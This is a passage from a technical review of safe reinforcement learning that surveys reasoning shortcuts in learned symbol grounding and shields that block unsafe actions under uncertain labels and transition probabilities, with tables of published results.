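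One of the tasks is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. In this system, "lava" has only the meaning the automaton gives it, and here that is a destination. The three destinations are interchangeable, so their symbols can be assigned in 3! = 6 ways. The gem and the empty squares don't affect the task, so each can get either of the two remaining symbols, which multiplies the count by 4. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps, 24 therefore fit every sequence of events, and only one of those is the intended map.

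### Shortcuts that no data can remove

Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds such maps for any task automaton. It starts with all 3,125 candidates and checks whether each one leaves the rewards unchanged on all sequences of one symbol. It discards those that fail, makes the sequences longer and checks again. It stops extending a sequence once both the original and the renamed version have reached states that the automaton can never leave, or if the added symbol changes neither state. These stopping rules keep the search finite, even though sequences can be of any length. The surviving maps are called unremovable, because they would fit even if the agent had experienced every possible sequence.

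For tasks that only involved visiting places, an average of 27.3 maps remained, including the intended one. For tasks that also had places to avoid, the average was 6. The search took less than a second on average, compared with about seven minutes for checking every map.

For safety, the number of surviving maps matters less than whether they all identify the hazard correctly. If the task is to visit the pickaxe and the door and never touch lava, eight maps survive: the two destinations can be swapped, and the gem and the empty squares can each get either neutral symbol. But all eight assign "lava" correctly, because no other symbol causes permanent failure. With a second forbidden substance, lava would again be ambiguous. An engineer can check this before training.

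The search also assumes complete data, including sequences in which the agent enters the lava. If the agent has avoided lava so far, more shortcuts will remain than the algorithm reports.

### When the agent learns the rule as well

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also removes the hand-written automaton. The transition and reward tables start as arbitrary numbers, and the program trains them together with the grounder. Softmax turns each row into probabilities, and a temperature setting can push each row towards a single choice, so that the result resembles an ordinary automaton. The designer sets the number of symbols and automaton states, while the possible rewards come from experience.

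On the same kinds of task, this system generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, and its advantage was largest on tasks with places to avoid. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate negative rewards for violations. Whether the automaton had 5 or 30 states made little difference. However, Dewidar and Umili gave the system the true number of symbols, five, and acknowledge that this number is often unknown in practice. The grounder has to merge some kinds of square if it has too few symbols, and may split one kind across several symbols if it has too many, much as Latplan gave one situation several codes.

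The learned automaton can help an agent earn reward, but it can't be used with a rule such as G ¬on_lava without further work, because its symbols are only numbered. If the grounder swaps symbols 2 and 4 and the automaton swaps the corresponding transition tables, every predicted reward stays the same. Five symbols can be numbered in 5! = 120 ways, all equally good for the task. In the 2024 system, the hand-written automaton limits which squares can count as "lava", but in the fully learnable system, nothing connects the word "lava" to any of the five numbers.

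A person could name the symbols after learning by looking at the images that activate each one. Marconato and colleagues warn that this works only if the learned symbols match the real categories one to one. If the penalties for lava and acid were the same, the system might use symbol 3 for both and use the spare symbol to divide the floor into two kinds. A rule could then not forbid lava while allowing acid, whatever name the person gave symbol 3.

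### Why reward alone does not fix the meaning

The argument behind these examples has four premises:

1. The training signal depends on the scene only through the output of the task's rule.
2. That rule gives the same output for some facts that a safety rule must keep apart.
3. The network is flexible enough to learn a wrong assignment as well as the right one.
4. Training selects a network only by how well it fits the signal.

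A network can therefore learn the wrong symbols and still get a perfect score, and more data of the same kind will not rule this out.

Marconato and colleagues show that if several combinations of symbols lead to the same output, some incorrect labelling function fits as well as the correct one, even with infinite data and a correct rule. They also restate a stronger result from earlier work, based on knowledge complexity, which is the average number of symbol combinations that an observed output rules out. With n possible combinations, the maximum is n − 1, reached when every output identifies a single combination. If knowledge complexity is any lower, some network has no error on the outputs but unlimited error on the symbols.

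In the lava and acid example, n is 3. A safe step rules out two symbols, but a violation rules out only one. The average number ruled out is therefore below 2 whenever the data contain violations, so the impossibility result applies.

If there are no shortcuts, any network that fits the outputs perfectly has learned the right symbols, provided the logical layer handles uncertainty in a certain way. When the network mixes two symbol combinations with different outputs, the layer must be less certain of any output than it would be for the clearer combination alone. Standard probabilistic logic meets this condition. Reward can therefore determine what symbols mean if the task depends on every distinction between them. Safety rules seldom depend on every distinction, because they typically group many different hazards together as "violation".

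The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Training favors some solutions over others, and natural categories might be easier for a network to learn than a mixture of pedestrians and red lights. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found evidence against relying on this. They trained networks on two small tasks, using every possible combination of symbols, until they had 30 nearly perfect models for each of three systems. All the models learned a shortcut when the output was the parity of three bits. When the output was the sum of two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of the models did, depending on the system. These networks processed the whole input at once, and the tasks were artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to robots. But the experiments show that a shortcut can be the normal result of successful training.

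### What extra information rules out

Every remedy weakens one of the premises by adding information or restricting the network. The lava and acid example shows how much the choice of remedy matters. The third column lists wrong assignments that would still let a robot with boots walk into lava.

| Added information | Assignments left | Still dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | swap, all acid |
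| A label for each hazard | intended | none |
| The symbols must allow the image to be rebuilt | intended, swap | swap |
| Crossing acid with boots is not a violation | intended, all acid | all acid |
| Crossing lava with boots is a violation | intended, all lava | none |
| Acid occurs only indoors, and some training violations were on lava outdoors | intended, all lava | none |

The two rows on boots show that the harmless experiment, crossing acid with boots on, leaves a dangerous assignment possible. To rule out every dangerous assignment by experience alone, the robot has to walk into lava with its boots on. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot needs information from another source.

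### Direct labels

The most direct way to match learned symbols to the safety rule's intended meaning is to have a person label lava and acid in some of the images. In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of facts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still be wrong on the others. The number of combinations doubles with each added true-or-false fact. Processing objects separately reduces the labelling needed, since a label for lava in one scene then applies in others.

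Marconato and colleagues measured the effect on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 true-or-false facts and four possible actions. They used DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. Their results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 100 is best.

| Training | Actions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
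| Actions, plus a bonus for varied symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and labels for the facts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The labels made the system much better at identifying the facts and slightly worse on the actions. A network trained on the labels alone scored 60.3 on the facts, so the remaining errors came largely from difficult images and the quality of the labels. For left turns, poor labels made the system mark the relevant facts as absent. The shortcuts became less severe, but a score of 60 is still too low for a safety engineer to treat the facts as correctly grounded.

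Two versions of this approach need less human labelling. One labels only a few typical examples of each symbol and trains the network to classify images by their similarity to these prototypes. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if the images of each category form a separate cluster. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, it worked on simple image tasks but did not prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. The other version gets the labels from a large pre-trained model, but this introduces that model's mistakes.

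### Several tasks

Training on a second task can help a system distinguish symbols that are interchangeable in the first. In another 2023 experiment, Marconato and colleagues showed networks pairs of handwritten digits from a small set of combinations. DeepProbLog's score on the digits was 0 when it learned only to add them, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned to do both. The two other systems scored 99.8 and 98.3 when they learned both tasks.

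The choice of training task affects which wrong readings of the symbols a network can learn. Suppose the training pairs are 4 and 5, with the sum 9, and 3 and 2, with the sum 5. A network can read the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Also asking which digit in each pair is larger rules out this reading, but the network could still read the digits as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Asking for the product of each pair rules out both readings.

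Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) bring this idea to reinforcement learning in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They train one grounder on 10,000 LTL formulas, and each formula has its own neural reward machine. The only rewards are 1 when the agent has satisfied the formula, −1 when it has permanently violated it, and 0 otherwise. The grounder would learn little from a single task with such sparse rewards. Across many tasks, the same symbol can appear in different positions, so a wrong meaning that fits one formula is likely to fail on another.

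In a grid world with a new layout in every episode, the grounder consistently converged within the first 5% of training. On tasks with something to avoid, the agent's average return was 0.990, against 0.992 for an agent with the correct labelling function. Both agents' returns fell to around 0.75 on formulas longer than those in training. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn usable symbols from rewards alone.

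The method has two drawbacks for safety. The grounder learned faster on avoidance tasks because violations gave it negative rewards, so the agent learned what the forbidden object was partly by touching it. Correct symbols also didn't guarantee correct behaviour. In a second environment, where the agent moves freely among coloured zones, the grounder exceeded 95% accuracy on avoidance tasks, but the agent's average return was −0.008, and an agent with perfect symbols averaged only 0.002. The tests were also fairly easy for a grounder, since every symbol referred to the agent's location and exactly one was true at a time.

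### Reconstruction and network design

A reconstruction penalty trains the network to rebuild the image from its symbols. If lava and acid look different but share a symbol, that symbol doesn't specify which to draw, so the penalty discourages merging them. It doesn't discourage swapping the two symbols, because the network can learn to draw lava whenever the symbol is "acid". The penalty also needs a separate channel for details such as lighting, and if information about the hazard leaks into that channel, the network can again use one symbol for both. Street scenes are also hard to rebuild.

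Network design can help without any labels. In the two experiments where most or all models had learned shortcuts, none did when each network processed one digit or bit at a time. A theorem in the survey helps explain why. It applies when one network reads each of k objects separately and the rule gives different outputs for any two different scenes that each consist of k identical objects. The error on the symbols then shrinks at least as fast as the kth root of the error on the outputs. Three bits meet the condition, because 000 has parity 0 and 111 has parity 1. Two bits don't, because 00 and 11 both have parity 0, and a network that swaps 0 and 1 still gets every parity right. Lava and acid fail the condition even with a single square, because both give "violation".

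Separate processing is also not enough when training covers only some combinations. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add digits using 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. All the networks read the digits separately. The table shows the networks' F1 scores on the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
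|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bonus for varied symbols | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for some symbols | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and bonus | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but got almost all the digits wrong. No remedy was enough on its own. The combinations that worked for two of the systems failed for the third, Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty for breaking the rule but predicts the sum with a separate network layer.

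Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each output of the network to one logical statement and encode the rules as a matrix. They report that this significantly reduces shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. One test uses the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which are consistent with three readings of the digits. But their rules for this test also require a sum of 5 to come from a 2 and a 3, and a sum of 6 from a 2 and a 4, although ordinary addition would allow other pairs. Such rules act much like labels for the digits, so we can't credit the improvement to the design alone.

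### Networks that admit several readings

If nobody can remove a shortcut, the system can at least show that it exists. The *bears* method trains an ensemble, usually of 5 to 10 networks, and rewards them for interpreting the symbols differently while still getting the outputs right. In the driving example, one network may report pedestrians as red lights and another may report red lights as pedestrians, but all of them must recognise green lights. The averaged prediction is then uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. According to the survey, *bears* significantly improves these uncertainty estimates, but it requires training several networks. A later method, NeSyDM, performs as well or better with one generative model.

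A single ordinary network often can't represent this uncertainty, because it predicts each symbol independently. Suppose the output shows that exactly one of two bits is 1, but not which. The right estimate is 50% for "1, 0" and 50% for "0, 1". A network that independently gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1 also assigns 25% to "1, 1", which contradicts the output.

A shield could use the ensemble by allowing an action only if it is safe under every network's reading. In the boots example, an ensemble with the intended assignment and the swap would forbid both lava and acid, so the robot would be safe but could never use its boots. An ensemble with only the swap and "all acid" would let the robot walk into lava, because both networks would read lava as acid. The protection therefore depends on including at least one network that recognises lava as lava, and nobody can check this without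 labels. The ensemble's uncertainty is more reliable for choosing which symbols to label. In experiments described in the survey, asking people about the symbols on which the ensemble was least certain reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than standard methods needed.

### Changing the rules

Adding facts to the rule can separate symbols without labels. In the driving example, a designer can add that red and green lights are never on together. This prevents the network from classifying a pedestrian as a red light when the picture also contains a green light. Adding that acid occurs only indoors likewise prevents the network from classifying outdoor lava as acid. This helps indoors only if the network recognises lava the same way everywhere. A network that also uses the surroundings could classify lava correctly outdoors but as acid indoors.

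Such facts take little effort to add, but someone has to know them, and they have to be true. Some tasks have none to add. In arithmetic, for example, the rules are fixed. The survey lists no experiments that measure how well this approach works. The approach's advantage is that an engineer can count the remaining shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss converts the count into a logic problem and estimates the number of solutions, assuming that the network processes its objects separately.

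Marconato and colleagues recommend choosing a remedy according to which confusions matter, and directly labelling the symbols that must stay distinct. For a robot with a fixed rule against both lava and acid, labelling the two separately isn't worth the effort. But the exception for boots came after training, when the network had already learned its symbols. Designers who expect their safety rules to change should therefore separately label any hazards that a future rule might treat differently, even if the present rule forbids them all.

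## Safety guarantees when the labels and the model are learned

A network that has learned the right meaning of "lava" still misreads some images. A shield also needs a model of where each action can lead, and if nobody supplies one, the robot has to learn that too. Three kinds of error can then let the robot into the lava:

- Wrong labels. The camera shows lava, but the network reports floor.
- Wrong transition probabilities. The model gives "forward" a 0.1% chance of sliding into the lava, but the true chance is 2%.
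- A bad abstraction. The model puts wet and dry floor in the same cell, although the robot slides only on wet floor.

More data corrects the transition probabilities, but it does not necessarily correct the labels or the abstraction. A network that mistakes dark lava for floor will mislabel it in every new sample. If a cell includes both wet and dry floor, more samples only give a more precise average of their transition probabilities.

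### How label errors add up

Suppose the network mislabels the robot's surroundings on 0.1% of steps, independently each time. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is then 63%. Many of these errors are harmless, since mistaking floor for lava only causes a detour, but others can lead to a violation. Until the first label error, a shielded robot behaves exactly as it would with perfect labels. Its chance of breaking the rule is therefore at most the chance it would have with perfect labels, plus the chance of a label error during the run. If the shield limits the chance of a violation to 5% with perfect labels, the bound rises to 68%. For label errors to add at most one percentage point to the bound over 1,000 steps, the network can make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

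Real errors are not independent. If the network fails to recognize dark, cooling lava, it mislabels it in every frame as the robot approaches. Errors can also be concentrated in a few runs without changing the average rate. If a dirty lens spoils every label in one run out of 1,000, the average is still 0.1%, but 99.9% of runs contain no errors. A majority vote over three frames would cut independent errors from 0.1% to about 0.0003%, but it would not reduce the errors caused by a dirty lens.

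The shield can worsen the effect of the network's errors because it blocks only the lava that the network recognises. If the shortest route crosses lava, an agent that maximises reward will learn to cross where the network misses it. The network's error rate on that route can then be far higher than on a test set of ordinary images.

### Reward machines with noisy labels

Parac and colleagues study noisy labels in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Their system, Prob-IRM, doesn't know for certain which state its reward machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each. One of their test worlds is an office of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. In one example the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is there. Because coffee machines are rare, a detection is real with a probability of only

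(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 65%

If the agent now walks into a wall and stays on the same square, it gets the same detection again. The program counts this as new evidence even though the agent has learned nothing, and its confidence that the agent has reached the coffee rises to 88% and then to 96%. Under the badge rule, a robot could wait beside something that looks like a badge until it was confident enough to enter the lab. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but saw little effect from it in their experiments.

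Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine. It samples ten versions of each noisy run, each with definite labels, and a logic-based learner searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. The learner can leave a run unexplained if it probably contains a sensor error. When detections were correct 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, the agents usually did about as well as agents with a hand-written machine. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did much worse under noise.

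When detections were 80% accurate, the agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but their performance fell at four and collapsed at five. If each of five detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right in only a third of runs, so the agents have few error-free examples to learn from.

Small errors can also build up inside the reward machine. The hand-written machine for the coffee-delivery task has a direct transition from "start" to "done" in case the coffee and the office are on the same square, so noisy sensors move a little probability along it at every step. A run ends once the estimated probability that it is over reaches 50%, so it can end too early. The machine that Prob-IRM learned for this task accumulated less probability in this way and outperformed the hand-written one.

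Two of the tests are discouraging for safety. In the first, classifiers trained on 1,000 random runs replaced the simulated sensors. Their average F1 score was 0.95 for mail but only 0.59, the lowest of all, for the objects the agent had to avoid. The second test treated a proposition as true whenever its probability exceeded a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but with 0.9 the program rejected every detection because none was more than 80% certain. A shield with that cut-off would never detect lava. Prob-IRM is designed to optimize reward and gives no bound on violations.

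### Shields that allow for several possible states

A shield can account for label errors by considering every state that the image might plausibly show. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to turn a network's output into a set of possible answers. The user chooses how often the set must contain the true state. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The case study is an experimental system that uses images to guide aircraft along taxiways.

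This guarantee applies to one step at a time. If the set contains the true state 99.9% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps is again 63%. The paper also proves a bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, but only for agents with perfect perception. Conformal prediction normally requires the labelled examples to resemble what the agent will see later, so it doesn't protect against a kind of lava missing from those examples.

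### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Suppose the labels are correct and only the transition probabilities are unknown. A robot beside the lava has tried "forward" 100 times and slid in twice. The observed frequency is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute such an interval for every transition and build a shield that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals.

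The program pairs each abstract state with a state of the rule's automaton, as in the safety game. For each pair s it calculates β(s), the lowest risk of ever breaking the rule that the agent can ensure if the probabilities are as bad as the intervals permit. In states where the run has already broken the rule, β is 1. In all others,

β(s) = min over actions a of max over permitted P of Σ P(s′) β(s′)

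The program applies this equation to all states repeatedly until the values converge. This is value iteration with the worst-case probabilities used in each update.

The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted risk for the whole run. Before each action, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each new budget must be at least the value of β at that state, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

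For example, suppose the current budget is 5%, and an action leads to state B with a probability between 10% and 30%, and otherwise to state A. β is 0 in A and 10% in B. The action's worst-case risk is 0.3 × 10% = 3%, so the shield allows it. The agent could then enter A with a budget of 2% and B with 12%, because 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. If β were 20% in B, the worst-case risk would be 6%. The shield would then let the agent choose this action with a probability of at most 5/6, and a risk-free action otherwise.

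Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk of a violation within the limit. Because one wrong interval can void this guarantee, the confidence level has to apply to all the intervals together. At 95% confidence, up to one data set in 20 could still produce a shield with no guarantee. With 1,000 transitions, each interval needs 99.995% confidence to reach 95% overall, which makes it wider.

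A shield that treats the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards, but it frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The shields with intervals met that level, though they earned less reward until they had more data. In a version of Pacman where moves sometimes fail, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the required level.

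The tests were small, covering six tasks with between 225 and 4,950 states in the shield's model, three training runs per setting and 15 episodes per evaluation. An agent that breaks the rule in 10% of episodes would still complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than the measured success rates, although the comparison shows that ignoring uncertainty can be dangerous.

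The data came from a simulator that could sample every action in every state up to 20,000 times. For a grid with 225 states and five actions, that is up to 22.5 million samples, including many moves into bombs, so a real robot could not collect such data safely.

People also supplied the labels and the abstraction. In Pacman, the designers dropped the coins and kept the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which the simulator provided exactly. The guarantee covers errors in the transition probabilities, but an error in the ghost's observed position or direction, or a badly chosen abstraction, would invalidate it.

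### What 1,000 clean samples show

Suppose the robot has tried "forward" 1,000 times beside the lava and never slid in. A shield that relies on observed frequencies would treat sliding as impossible. The 95% interval in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, before any correction for the number of transitions, runs from 0 to

1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.37%

If the true probability of a slide were 0.37%, the robot would have a 2.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without one. Its chance of completing the next 1,000 steps without a slide would also be 2.5%, so the data are compatible with a risk of up to 97.5% over those steps. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would require about 367,000 samples without a slide.

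Knowing which transitions are impossible changes this. If a wall stands between the robot and the lava, the designer can set the probability of sliding in to exactly zero, whatever the sample size. Otherwise the program needs p_min, a known lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. If p_min is 1% and all 1,000 samples end on the same square, the lower bound on the probability of reaching that square is 99.63%. At the chosen confidence, this leaves at most 0.37% for all other transitions, which is below p_min, so none of them can exist. If p_min is 0.1%, the same conclusion takes about 3,700 samples. As with the certificates that Akshay and colleagues studied, the samples can't establish p_min.

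### Shields that change during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues avoid the separate sampling phase by having the agent collect data as it learns its task. The program recomputes the shield as its estimates of the transition probabilities improve. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

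The agent then has to choose between safety and information. Suppose an action's chance of reaching an unsafe state lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper bound of 30% and blocks the action, so the agent can't gather the data that would narrow the interval. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound of 10% and allows the action, which lets the agent gather that data but may expose it to a risk above the limit.

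The shield of Brorholt and colleagues also has no violation budget. It checks whether the agent can keep its risk of a violation within a limit over a fixed number of steps from the current state, but doesn't count the risk the agent has already taken. An agent that takes a 5% risk in each of ten successive periods has a total risk of about 40%. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

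*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield without a complete model. It uses safety signals for single steps to train a critic, a network that estimates how likely a whole option is to finish safely. The shield's reliability therefore depends on how accurate these estimates are. On navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks single steps, and the agents did their tasks equally well.

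### Learned abstractions with bounds

If a designer can't say which details matter, the program has to learn the abstraction as well. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a policy trained in a continuous environment, for example to balance a pole on a cart. They record the policy in action and train an autoencoder to turn each state into a code of 9 to 16 bits. The program also learns the rewards and transition probabilities for these codes, and a distilled policy that imitates the original but takes only the codes as input. A model checker can then calculate the risk of a violation in the resulting finite MDP.

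Some of the bits store the labels, so states with different labels never share a code. This meets the extra condition for a bisimulation with safety labels, provided someone supplies correct labels.

The calculated risk is useful only if the finite model behaves like the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues measure this with two "local losses", which are averages over the states that the distilled policy visits. The reward loss is the average difference between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss L is the average, over states and actions, of the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of next codes. For example, if the real chance of reaching a lava code is 3% but the model gives 1%, and the model's only other error is to overestimate one other code by 2 percentage points, the difference for that state and action is 2 percentage points.

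They prove that, averaged over the visited states,

|risk in the environment − risk in the model| ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

Here "risk" is the discounted probability of reaching a state with a given label, so later violations count less. The same expression bounds the average bisimulation distance between a state and its code. This distance is 0 if the two are bisimilar and grows as their labels and future behaviour diverge.

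The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, a transition loss of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.99, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. In tests on five standard control tasks, the estimated loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Even at 0.2, the bound exceeds 1 if γ is above 0.83. At that value of γ, a violation ten steps ahead counts for 16% as much as an immediate one, so the bound is informative only about the next few steps.

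The true losses are often lower than these estimates because the program can't measure L directly. It uses an upper bound instead, the average probability that the model assigned to codes that did not occur. For a fair coin flip, this average is 0.5 even for a perfect model. About 33,000 steps are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, but more steps would not remove the gap between the average and L.

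The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, so the codes kept what the agents needed for their tasks. The safety guarantee covers only the distilled policy, not the original network, and only over the distribution of states that this policy visits in the long run. Anyone who retrains the policy has to measure the losses again.

An average can also hide a rare hazard, as in the warehouse corridor. For two states with the same code, Delgrange and colleagues prove a separate bound on the difference in risk. It multiplies γL / (1 − γ) by (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)), where ξ is the share of time the policy spends in each state. If the robot spends 1% of its time in state u, where the person is in the way, and 99% in v, the second factor is about 101. The guarantee is therefore weakest for states the robot rarely visits.

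### Looking ahead in a learned model

Delgrange and colleagues check a policy after training, whereas *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) uses a learned model to block unsafe actions during training. The method, called latent shielding, extends Dreamer, an agent that learns a compact internal model of its environment and trains on runs simulated with that model. Latent shielding adds a classifier that predicts which internal states are violations, trained on a signal that reports whether each real step was safe.

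Before each action, the shield samples several imagined futures (in a grid task, 20 futures of two steps each). If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions. If it finds no safe action, the agent acts at random. The table compares this with a shield that looks ahead in the real simulator. All figures are averages over five trained agents.

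| Violations | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, whole training | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Fixed grid, per test episode | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Varied grids, whole training | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Varied grids, per test episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Driving with unreliable controls, whole training | 158 | 92 | 80 |
| Driving with unreliable controls, per test episode | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

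The latent shield cut violations in the grid tests to about a seventh. But during training on varied grids, it prevented only 8% of violations, a difference well within the variation between agents. The agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like, unless someone trains the model beforehand. An untrained classifier might also mark every state as unsafe and stop the agent from exploring, so the team switched the shield on only after some training.

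The simulator-based shield kept the agent out of every unsafe square. However, when He and colleagues compared the agents' predictions for one sequence of moves, this agent's model was less accurate than the latent-shield agent's. They suggest that the model may have represented unsafe states poorly because the agent had never entered one.

He et al. acknowledge that latent shielding loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields. Even a perfect model would not restore them. With 20 sampled futures and the team's final threshold of 12.5% in the grid, an action with a 5% risk would pass the check 92% of the time. The shield also looks only two steps ahead, so it misses any violation that is farther away but already unavoidable.

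### What each guarantee covers

The robust shield has the strongest guarantee of these methods, but it also assumes the most. If anything in the second column is wrong, the result in the last column may not hold.

| Method | Given | Learned | Guaranteed or observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM, by Parac and colleagues | Propositions, sensors and their error rates; whether each run succeeded or failed | Reward machine and policy | No safety guarantee; good rewards in tests |
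| *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* | Model of the environment; labelled examples | Perception network | For each observation, the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the action is acceptable throughout the set |
| Robust shield, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Labels, abstraction and simulator; possible transitions or p_min | Intervals for transition probabilities | For every policy that obeys the shield, a worst-case limit on the risk over the whole run, with stated confidence |
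| Adaptive shield with robust intervals, by Brorholt and colleagues | Safe states and possible transitions | Transition probabilities | If the intervals are correct, a safe enough continuation for a fixed number of steps, where one exists |
| Option shield, by Ascari and colleagues | Safety signals for single steps | Critic for whole options | Safer training in navigation tests |
| Discrete latent model, by Delgrange and colleagues | Labels and a trained policy | Abstraction, finite model and distilled policy | For the distilled policy only, a bound on the average error in discounted risk over the states it visits, with stated confidence |
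| Latent shield, by He and colleagues | A signal for each violation | Model of the environment and violation classifier | No formal guarantee; fewer violations in tests |
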